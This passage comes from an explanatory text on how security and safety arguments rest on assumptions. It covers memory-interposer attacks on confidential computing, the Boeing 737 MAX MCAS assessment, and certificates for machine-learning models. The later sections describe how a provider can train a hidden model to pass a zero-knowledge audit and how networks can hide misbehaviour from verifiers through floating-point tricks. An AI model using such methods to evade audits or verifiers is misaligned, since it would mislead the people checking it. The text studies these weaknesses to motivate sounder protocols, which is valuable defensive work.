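In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind in *DDRop*. Their interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, drops selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor keeps reading the old contents as if they were new. In TDX's default mode, they could switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copy out its memory. In both TDX modes, they could start their own virtual machine with any contents and give it the attestation record of a legitimate one, so that it passed the remote check. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP was more limited and that Intel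 and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models.

AMD is adding protection against physical attacks to a different product. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a version of AMD's Versal chips, intended for defence and industrial systems among others, with a layer of sensors bonded to the back. If someone removes the layer, the chip will not start. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD had earlier called physical probing of an older chip family "outside the threat model", so a company can change which attacks it covers when it sees a market for doing so. However, the sensors guard the chip itself and would not obviously detect a circuit board in a memory slot.

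### Whether an excluded attack is a flaw

The vendors have a reasonable case for declaring physical attacks out of scope. The attacks leave the security argument valid, and Intel listed the excluded threats, as Hall and colleagues recommend, four years before anyone exploited the gap. Every product has to exclude some threats. A CVE would also lead administrators to look for a patch, and no software update can restore the integrity tree.

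Vendors do repair flaws that fall within their threat models. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from ETH Zurich that uses only software, including malicious motherboard firmware. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD assigned the attack a CVE and released updates. Fabricked and DDRop have much the same consequences for the customer, since both let an attacker put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation. The threat model determined whether AMD or Intel was responsible for a fix, regardless of how badly the customer was harmed.

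So the defence shows that the products meet their specifications, but it leaves open whether those specifications suit the purpose for which people buy the products. The vendors' case on that point is much weaker. Customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the machine's owner. If the security argument holds only as long as nobody inserts a device next to the memory, they still have to trust the owner and everyone the owner lets into the building.

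In Murray and van Oorschot's terms, the absence of an interposer is an environmental assumption, which the operator can check. But here the operator is the potential attacker, and the customer cannot inspect the machine. Attestation doesn't help, because the attacks let a compromised machine produce a valid report.

The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News that a stolen key allows any hacker to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". Without access to the provider's data centre, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to make an unprotected machine pass attestation. A customer who accepts every report with a valid Intel signature therefore relies on the physical security of every machine whose key Intel has certified. Intel points out that platform owners can show during attestation which machines they control. Customers who check this can reject attackers who use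 their own servers, but the check doesn't protect them from a dishonest provider.

The exclusions go beyond physical attacks. *TDXRay* (2026) studies what a cloud operator can infer from a protected machine's memory accesses, and its summary observes that most deployments leave such side channels out of their threat models. This leaves application developers to deal with the leaks, but they lack practical tools for measuring them. AMD responded that the techniques were known, documented and out of scope. Each exclusion is defensible on its own, but customers have to consider them together, and few will have read the documents that contain them.

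### Private AI on rented machines

Suppose a hospital sends patients' records to an AI model that another company runs on rented servers. The hospital wants to keep the records from both the AI company and the data centre's owner. The AI company wants to stop the owner from copying its model. Both depend on the TEE for this protection, but the owner has physical access to the servers.

Vendors advertise confidential computing for this case. In a 2026 AMD announcement about AI servers at Google Cloud, a Google executive says customers need confidence that their data stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure". The servers use AMD's SEV technology to keep prompts and model weights encrypted in the main processor's memory. The interposer attacks target encryption of that memory, though none of the researchers mentioned here tested this system. The TEE.fail researchers did show that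 an attacker with stolen attestation keys can run AI workloads with no protection while Nvidia's attestation check still succeeds, so the hospital would see a valid report and send the records.

How well the guarantee protects a hospital depends on the attacker. It protects well against an intruder who breaks into the provider's software from abroad, because the published protections against software attacks remain and the vendors repair them when they fail. It also helps against a curious administrator who has a password but no access to the server room. Against a technician with access, the hospital is protected only about as well as the provider's locks and cameras allow. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering in the supply chain and access under legal compulsion, since a court order may leave the provider no choice but to grant access.

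The risk also depends on the provider's size. An interposer has to be installed in each server separately, so a large company that wanted to spy on all its customers would need many devices and many technicians who kept quiet. Someone who rents out a few machines from his own premises could do it in an afternoon with one device. Both can show customers the same kind of attestation report. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. A hospital might do this by sending an auditor, but a person who types a private question into a chat service has to rely on what the provider says.

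## The Boeing 737 MAX: assumptions about pilots in a safety assessment

The safety argument for the Boeing 737 MAX depended on its two pilots acting within seconds if an automatic function went wrong. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights a false reading from one sensor, not an attack, set off a function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might act when it should not, and had concluded that pilots would cope.

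### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines. Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) countered this by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

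The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, issued in September 2019, describes the original cycle:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS compares the measured angle of attack with a limit that depends on speed.
2. If the angle is above the limit, MCAS turns the stabilizer to lower the nose.
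3. When the angle falls below the limit, MCAS turns the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots can stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the angle still reads high, MCAS starts again five seconds later.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS acted on the reading from one sensor without checking it against the other. If that sensor was stuck at a high value, lowering the nose did not bring the reading down, so MCAS pushed the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it.

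### How certification argues for safety

To get an airliner approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a manufacturer lists the ways each function can fail and classifies each failure by its effect. The class determines how rare the failure has to be. The definitions below come from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash.

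| Class | Effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | One in a thousand |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or significantly more work for the crew | Between minor and hazardous |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too burdened to be relied on | One in ten million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | One in a billion |

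The case for MCAS then has the usual four steps, with hazards in place of attackers:

1. System model: MCAS turns the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, up to a fixed limit. The written assessment describes an early version that acted only at high speed.
2. Hazards: MCAS turns the stabilizer when it should not, possibly as far as the limit.
3. Assumptions: pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They immediately trim away any extra force on the control column, which means adjusting the stabilizer until they no longer have to push or pull. They also follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.
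4. Asserted property: in normal flight, the effect is no worse than "major", and the equipment is reliable enough for that class.

The third step largely determines the fourth. A malfunction can destroy the aircraft if pilots leave it uncorrected, but it only adds to their workload if they correct it at once. The malfunction's rating also determined how closely Boeing had to examine it. According to a passage of the Lion Air report quoted by AirInsight, the "major" rating did not require a more rigorous analysis. The assumption that pilots would respond well therefore helped to justify not examining that assumption more closely.

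### Four seconds

The assumed pilot response time was four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), traces the figure to FAA guidance for test flights. The JATR was a team from the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities outside the United States.

Test pilots know which fault is coming and could correct it at once. Under the guidance, they therefore wait before responding, usually one second for recognising the fault and three more for reacting. According to JATR, manufacturers seem to have treated this minimum delay as the maximum time airline pilots would take to respond correctly. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS moves the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily correct.

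JATR found no studies that supported these times. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. FAA experiments with general-aviation pilots had found that some took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer times than those in the guidance, even for events the pilots expected. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. As with the rule about special characters in passwords, a prediction about people remained standard practice for decades with little checking.

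### The simulator and the accident flights

Boeing tested pilots' response to unwanted MCAS activation in an engineering simulator. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have, and the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the activation, whatever the cause.

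The cause matters because a false angle of attack reading also sets off other warnings, such as the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

| | Boeing's simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the MCAS fault | Moving trim wheel, heavy column, falling nose | The same |
| Stick shaker | Off | On from around take-off |
| Airspeed and altitude displays | No disagreement alerts | Left and right sides disagreed |
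| Pilots | Test pilots | Airline crews on scheduled flights |

On the Lion Air accident flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators found a repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor. The stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and later pushed it down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully at the end.

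The NTSB account of the Ethiopian flight is based on preliminary data. The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS then moved the stabilizer for nine seconds. The captain began a partial correction about three seconds after the movement stopped and about twelve seconds after it began, which is three times the assumed delay.

The Ethiopian crew then did much of what the procedure required. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had told pilots to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches and leave it disconnected for the rest of the flight. The crew used the switches, but the stabilizer was still holding the nose down. With the motor disconnected, pilots have to trim by turning a wheel by hand, which JATR warns takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. The recorder showed brief electric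 trim inputs shortly before impact, consistent with the crew having reconnected the motor, and MCAS acted again five seconds later. JATR also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the hand wheel.

On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft had the same fault, and the crew recovered. According to KNKT, the captain compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. He then checked both displays against the standby instrument and eventually used the cutout switches, after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit had warned him that the aircraft was diving. The automatic movements stopped at 14:28:08, more than two minutes after the captain radioed an urgency message at 14:25:46. This interval is only roughly comparable with the four seconds, because the first officer had been trimming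 against MCAS in the meantime. The flight shows that recovery was possible, but it gives little support to the assumption that crews would quickly identify the fault.

Boeing's tests provided evidence about the first of these probabilities, while the safety argument needed the second:

> P(the crew responds in time, given that MCAS acts wrongly)
>
> P(the crew responds in time, given that MCAS acts wrongly because a sensor has failed)

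They are not equal, because the sensor failure affected more than MCAS. It both caused the emergency and made it harder to recognise.

### What Boeing redid when MCAS became stronger

Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable. *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a news story on the Lion Air findings, reports that the limit on stabilizer movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

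At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS needs about 2.2 seconds to move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees and 9.3 seconds to move it 2.5 degrees. The second figure is close to the nine- and ten-second movements on the accident flights. If the earlier version moved at the same rate, it would have reached its limit within the assumed four seconds, whatever the pilots did. With the higher limit, a slow response let the stabilizer move more than twice as far as the four-second assumption allowed. Raising the limit made the aircraft's safety depend much more on an assumption that nobody had properly tested.

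According to JATR, Revision C of the software requirements contained only the high-speed values, Revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

| Part of the assessment | What happened after the change |
|---|---|
| Hazard class | Pilots re-evaluated it in a motion simulator; it stayed "major" |
| Written system safety assessment | Boeing did not update it beyond Revision C |
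| Analysis of single and combined failures | Boeing had not updated it when it introduced MCAS, and did not do so now |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Boeing did not add the low-speed function |
| Crew workload with a false angle of attack | Boeing never carried out a complete assessment that included MCAS |

Accounts of the simulator work conflict. The NTSB describes tests of unwanted stabilizer movement to MCAS's maximum limit and says the re-evaluation followed a design change in March 2016. But AirlineRatings reports that the Lion Air investigators found Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. One possible explanation is that a test pilot who responds in four seconds stops the stabilizer at about one degree, before it reaches the limit. Even if the NTSB account is right, those tests left out the other alarms.

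Boeing concluded on paper that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. But if MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and a distracted crew reverses only 2 degrees, the stabilizer is 2 degrees out of position after four activations, even though the crew has responded every time.

The analysis of combined failures had a different flaw. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing examined only what it regarded as the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. It had already classified this case as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not make the classification worse, and Boeing did not revise the analysis. This approach was conservative only about severity. A catastrophic event may be acceptable if it requires two rare failures together, but not if one failed sensor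 can cause it. The unrevised analysis did not show that, with MCAS, one failed sensor could.

The FAA's rules for modified aircraft also drew attention away from the sensors. The rules required Boeing to examine each change and the areas it affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require Boeing to examine them, even though MCAS depended on them.

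### The two faults

The safety case relied on an assumption about pilots that had never been realistically tested and a written system model that described a weaker MCAS than the one that flew. Correcting only one of these flaws might not have been enough.

Someone had to test the final design with a failed sensor and pilots who were not expecting the failure. Even with every document up to date, Boeing would still have needed to know how pilots respond. Its own pilots re-evaluated the hazard after the 2016 change and saw no reason to raise its class, so the same assumption would probably have led to the same conclusion. If Boeing had tested ordinary airline crews with all the alarms, but on the early version, the smaller stabilizer movement might have caused them little trouble.

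Comparing the two sensors could have prevented both accidents without any change in the pilots' behaviour. JATR found that Boeing's instructions for safe design called for removing a hazard, or adding protective features and warnings, before relying on pilot action. In Murray and van Oorschot's terms, a surprised pilot's reaction time is largely a domain hypothesis, because training can shorten it somewhat but a manufacturer cannot set it at four seconds.

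### Why the assumptions had seemed reasonable

Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and those assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. It expected an MCAS fault to look like a runaway stabilizer, a failure for which every 737 crew has a memorised procedure. In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing also said that pilots could return to level flight with the control column alone or by trimming. Its engineers did not consider MCAS new, because a military tanker already used a version of it. They regarded high speed as the critical case, so they saw no need to revise the written assessment when they extended MCAS to low speeds.

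The FAA could cite the safety record of aircraft certified this way. The covering letter to the JATR findings gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. This record is good evidence that the process worked for many functions, but weak evidence of how pilots would respond to a fault that almost none of them had met. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules in treating the MAX as a modified 737.

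Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous model. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to it. Pilots also could not look up MCAS in the crew manual. A draft had described it, but the description was removed in early 2016, at about the time of the low-speed change.

Boeing had recorded its assumptions, as Loscocco and colleagues recommend, but in internal documents separate from its main requirements database. The FAA received only a summary, late in the process, and different groups received fragments of the information about MCAS. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, while about 1,500 worked in the Boeing organisation that certified parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The JATR team believed that fuller FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

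### Testing the assumption and depending on it less

The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked the FAA to require Boeing, and then other manufacturers, to reconsider every safety assessment that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alarms a failure could set off. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and to write those methods into its rules. A joint FAA-industry study had already called for better methods in 2002.

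JATR members wanted manufacturers to justify a response time for each failure instead of using the general four-second assumption. They also advised the FAA to examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic. This would keep an optimistic assumption from lowering a hazard's class and thereby reducing scrutiny. They recommended updating the rule on system safety assessments, for which an advisory group had proposed changes in 2001. The FAA issued a revised rule in August 2024.

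In its review for the return to service, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands among the problems for Boeing to fix. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. As a result, a single bad sensor no longer requires pilots to react faster than they typically do.

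## Certificates for machine-learning models: a proved property narrower than the claim

Boeing's simulator tests checked an easier condition than the one its safety argument depended on. Certificates for machine-learning models often have the same flaw, even though they contain proofs instead of tests. Robustness certificates show that small changes to an input will not change a model's answer, and audit certificates show that a model its owner keeps secret has passed a test. In both cases, the theorem can be correct while the buyer takes it to mean something much broader.

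### A distance within which the answer cannot change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". Most image classifiers are neural networks, large formulas whose numbers a training program has adjusted to fit labelled examples. An attacker can usually make the network give a different answer by changing a photograph in a way no person would notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, but others later broke most of them with stronger attacks. A certificate is meant to end that cycle by proving that no change up to a certain size will alter the network's answer.

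A classifier g is certifiably robust at an input x, with radius r, if somebody has proved the following:

> g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < r

Here x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel, and δ is a list of changes to them. The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (Some certificates use the largest single change instead.)

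One widely used method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible radius. They start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The radius is

> r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

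- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which follows the normal distribution (the bell curve).
- p_A is the probability that f gives the most common answer to a noisy copy of x.
- p_B is the probability that f gives the second most common answer.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so

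> r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Changing x by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the share of copies that get each answer can change. In the worst case, the boundary between f's two classes is flat and at right angles to δ. The share that get the original answer then falls from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/0.5), so that answer keeps its majority until ‖δ‖ reaches 0.64, where the share is one half. Since f might have such a boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

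The argument has the usual four steps:

1. System model: g is a mathematical function. The proof assumes nothing about how f works.
2. Threat model: the attacker knows everything about f and g, and may make any change to x that is shorter than r.
3. Assumptions: p_A is at least, and p_B at most, the value used in the formula. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates them by sampling, and the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty.
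4. Asserted property: g gives the changed input the same answer as x.

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same within a given radius of an input, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that calls everything a cat has an infinite radius at every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right with at least a given radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% between the noise levels used for those two results. These figures are now out of date, but at the time smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had got to work on full-size ImageNet pictures.

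### Rain, rotation and stickers

A radius of 0.64 is small. Within it, an attacker can change one colour value by 163 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a hundred values by 16 each, or a thousand by 5 each. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and some everyday changes affect many of them. The lengths below are calculated for invented pictures of that size.

| Change | Approximate length |
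|---|---|
| Brightening every value by one step out of 255 | 1.5 |
| Putting a white sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a black surface | 17 |
| Rotating a black-and-white edge, 224 pixels long, by half a degree | More than 20 |

All three lie outside the certified distance, including the first, which nobody would see, so the theorem does not cover them. The classifier may still handle them correctly.

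*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the same criticism of research on attacks. It calls many of the threat models "narrow and artificial" because they limit the attacker to changes within a mathematical distance of the original input, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. Researchers use distance because they can define it mathematically, but nobody has a formula for all the ways a stop sign can look in fog. The report also notes that formal verification often cannot deal with properties of this kind. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, since ordinary smoothing yields only a round one, and these help if the designer knows which shape the real changes have.

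The threat model is conservative about faint pixel noise, since it includes patterns no camera would produce, but it leaves out the effects of ordinary weather. The certificate is still useful within its radius, even for a photograph that may already have been altered. If the photograph as received has a certified radius of 0.64 and the alteration was smaller than that, the model would have given the original the same answer.

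### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Smoothing uses only the outputs of f. Programs called verifiers instead analyse a network's weights, the numbers set by training, and try to prove that no input within a given distance changes the answer. Most model the network as calculating with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation.

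Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs where the rounding matters. They trained small networks on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), and used a verifier called MIPVerify. Then they attacked in three steps:

1. They dimmed a certified image until the verifier only just certified it. Dimming it by less than a further ten-millionth would have made the verifier refuse.
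2. They had the verifier find the most dangerous image within the permitted distance, the one on which the network came closest to changing its answer.
3. They made tiny random changes to that image until rounding errors in the actual program tipped the answer over.

Tests of 32 images from each of two collections, with five ways of running the network, produced counterexamples to the verifier's claim in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, produced them in half of its 64 cases.

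Jia and Rinard deliberately prepared images with almost no margin, so the 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of certified photographs are unsafe. But a certificate is supposed to hold for every input within its distance, including those an attacker prepares. It is also unclear how many of the refuted claims were true even of the exact network, because MIPVerify relies on a commercial solver that also rounds.

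Jia and Rinard examined several repairs:

| Repair | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Verify for a distance of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999 | It guarantees nothing, since an attacker who designs the network can magnify the rounding error |
| Have the verifier calculate exactly | The network must then calculate exactly as well, and they knew of no deep-learning library that does |
| Have the verifier keep an upper and a lower bound on every rounded result | The bounds hold only for one way of running the network |
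| Restrict weights and intermediate results to coarse steps, so that rounding errors disappear | Researchers had studied the training of such networks much less |

The last repair changes the system to fit the proof, as strict key exchange did for SSH.

Some verifiers already kept upper and lower bounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this does not solve the problem either. Such a verifier allows for its own rounding and correctly bounds the output of the exact network. The deployed network is a different object, because in floating-point arithmetic the order of additions affects the result:

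> (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
>
> (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

Double-precision (64-bit) numbers cannot represent 2^53 + 1, so the 1 disappears in the first line. The order in which a computer adds numbers depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of images it processes at once.

An attacker who supplies the network can exploit this. Szász and colleagues added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above, and connected it so that one result left the network's output unchanged and the other made it misclassify. Run on the same graphics processor with the PyTorch library, one of their networks recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits when it received them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

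They then gave five such networks to eight verifiers, some in several configurations. Every verifier caught the easiest hidden behaviour, but none caught the hardest or the one that depended on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The hardest never appeared in the eight environments they tried, though a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

Szász and colleagues offer no fix. They expect that a verifier that is sound for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the machine, ideally that it always adds numbers in one known order. In Murray and van Oorschot's terms, this would be an environmental assumption. To meet it, the operator would have to give up some of the speed gained by letting the hardware choose the order. Work on the problem continues with *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which concerns certificates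 for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic.

Rounding is a real gap in the proofs, but for most users it matters less than the choice of distance. Fog occurs without an attacker, whereas exploiting rounding requires an attacker who has either an input with almost no margin or control over the network itself. Such control is a serious concern for anyone who downloads a network and trusts it because a verifier approved it. The 2025 workshop report also says that formal verification still has serious trouble with large systems and that statistical methods give only probabilistic guarantees.

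### A hidden model passes its audit

An insurer may want to keep secret the model it uses to decide claims, while an auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate. Cryptographers have designed protocols for this situation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) calls them cryptographic model certification and shows that many of them certify too little.

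The protocols use two tools. A commitment is a short string that the insurer publishes. It fixes the model without revealing it, and the insurer cannot later claim to have meant a different one. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A typical audit goes like this:

1. The auditor sends the insurer an audit dataset, or both use a public one.
2. The insurer commits to its model and, in some schemes, to the training data.
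3. The insurer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model's error on the audit dataset is below a limit.
4. After the audit, the insurer can attach a proof to each decision that it came from the committed model.

In the terms of a security argument, this exchange of messages is the system model. The threat model is an insurer who may choose any model and any training data. The assumptions are that nobody can open a commitment in two ways or prove a false statement. The asserted property is that the committed model makes few errors on the audit dataset.

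### Training on the exam

Suppose the insurer wants to refuse as many claims as possible. It sees the audit dataset before it commits, so it can build a model that is right on exactly those cases. Luck and colleagues describe a simple way to do this with a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of threshold questions, such as whether the claimant is over 40.

1. It puts every audit case into the training data with the correct answer.
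2. For every audit case and every feature, such as age, it adds two invented cases, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value. It labels them all "refuse".
3. It trains the tree in the standard way until the tree fits all the training data.

Luck and colleagues prove that the resulting tree approves a claim only if it is almost identical to an audit case. The tree gets every audit case right and refuses nearly all other claims. The insurer could even prove in zero knowledge that it had trained the model correctly, because it manipulated only the training data, which the protocol keeps secret.

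They tested the attack on six public datasets, including census records on employment and data on loan defaults. They divided each into three parts: 30% for evaluation, 1,000 records for the audit (500 in the smallest dataset) and the rest for training. They varied the strength of the attack from 0, which was honest training, to 1, where they surrounded every audit record with wrongly labelled neighbours and reversed every label in the ordinary training data. They then compared each tree's accuracy on the audit records with its accuracy on the evaluation records, which stand for the customers it would later be used on, and averaged the results over ten runs.

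In one of these attacks, the model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh records from the same source. Random guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. The model did worse because the attackers had reversed the labels, which few real companies would have a reason to do. Their simulation of the insurer is more realistic. On the employment data, the model had a normal refusal rate and nearly perfect accuracy in the audit, but on fresh records it refused almost everyone and was right about 60% of the time.

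The same approach defeats fairness audits that compare how often a model gives two groups a favourable answer. The trees gave men and women favourable answers at almost the same rate during the audit, but afterwards the difference between the rates was almost as large as possible.

Neural networks are harder to control in this way. On the employment data, they averaged 88.8% in the audit and 69.8% on held-out records. That gap is large enough to mislead an auditor. However, Luck and colleagues call their evidence on neural networks preliminary, and their proof covers only decision trees.

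An auditor might also ask for proof that the training data resemble the audit data. Luck and colleagues defeated this check by adding extra copies of the audit records, which made the forged data match the audit data better than honest data did. For age, a standard test of whether two averages differ gave 0.65 for the honest data and 0.003 for the forged data, where 0 means a perfect match. Such a close match might make an auditor suspicious, but the attacker can add fewer copies.

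### Sound cryptography, wrong property

Nothing in these attacks breaks the cryptography. The insurer proves a true statement about the model it committed to. The statement names one particular dataset, and a proof system guarantees only the statement it receives. Luck and colleagues write the difference as two conditions:

The proved property, f, is that the model passes the test on the audit dataset. The broader claim, F, is that the model would probably pass the same test on a new dataset from the same source.

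The schemes prove a property f that is narrower than F, the property the auditor wants. Even if the system model, the threat model and the assumptions are all accurate, so that f holds for the real system, the proof does not establish F. IronFleet's specification had a similar fault because it did not require the server to carry out each request only once.

Machine-learning students learn not to test a model on its training data, but secrecy makes this mistake easier to miss. An ordinary auditor could look through the training data and find the test examples in it, but a zero-knowledge protocol is designed to keep that data hidden.

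Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The number needs some explanation:

- Three schemes are vulnerable as described. One of them assumes that the provider commits to its training data honestly, and another does not use cryptographic proofs at all.
- Three do not say when the provider sees the audit data. They suggest using public datasets, and in that case they are vulnerable.
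- Three resist the attack. One makes the provider commit to the model before the client reveals the test data. The other two check the model's behaviour on customers' queries while it is in use.

Like the 1989 analysis of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the scheme that assumes honest training data leaves out the dishonest participant. An auditor worries about a provider that might supply dishonest data, which the scheme rules out by assumption.

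### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues propose a stronger definition, which concerns future data. It requires that if a provider passes the audit, then with high probability the model it committed to satisfies a slightly relaxed version of F. The relaxation is necessary because an auditor sees only a sample, which never matches its source exactly.

The proposed repair changes the order of the steps. The auditor draws and reveals a fresh random dataset only after the provider has committed to the model, and the provider then proves that the committed model passes. The dataset is therefore independent of both the model and its training data, so the provider cannot tailor the model to it.

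For accuracy, the definition uses a target error rate t and a margin δ:

| | Condition | Example with t = 5% and δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Model that should pass | True error at most t | 5% |
| What the auditor checks | Error on the sample at most t + δ | 7% |
| What a pass guarantees | True error at most t + 2δ | 9% |

The auditor may wrongly fail a model that meets the first condition, or wrongly pass one that violates the third. With n records in the sample, each of these has a probability of at most

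> 2e^(−2nδ²)

For 10,000 records and a margin of 2%, this is 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. Halving the margin to 1% at the same confidence takes four times as many records. With 1,000 records, the size of most audits in the experiments, that confidence requires a margin of about 6%, so a pass would guarantee only that the true error is below about 18%.

The formula works only if the model was fixed before the auditor drew the sample. Three of the vulnerable schemes need no new cryptography, because their proofs can serve as the last step of the new protocol.

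The repair depends on several assumptions, most of which concern the auditor:

- The auditor follows the protocol and does not leak the dataset in advance.
- The records come at random from the same source as the cases the model will decide later. If the insurer's customers change, the guarantee no longer describes them.
- The auditor knows the correct answer for every record.
- Each audit uses new data, because the provider has usually seen the old data by the end.

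The last assumption takes a lot of resources to meet. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives, using further cryptography to keep the dataset hidden during the audit or auditing continuously on customers' queries. The limit on wrong verdicts also applies to each attempt separately, so a provider who could submit 1,000 bad models, each to a fresh audit, might have up to about a 50% chance of getting at least one through.

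The new guarantee is also an average. A model with a true error of 5% could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of customers. It could also contain a hidden trigger that almost never occurs by chance but that an attacker can supply. A robustness certificate does cover deliberate changes, but only small ones to a single input, and it does not measure how often the model is right.

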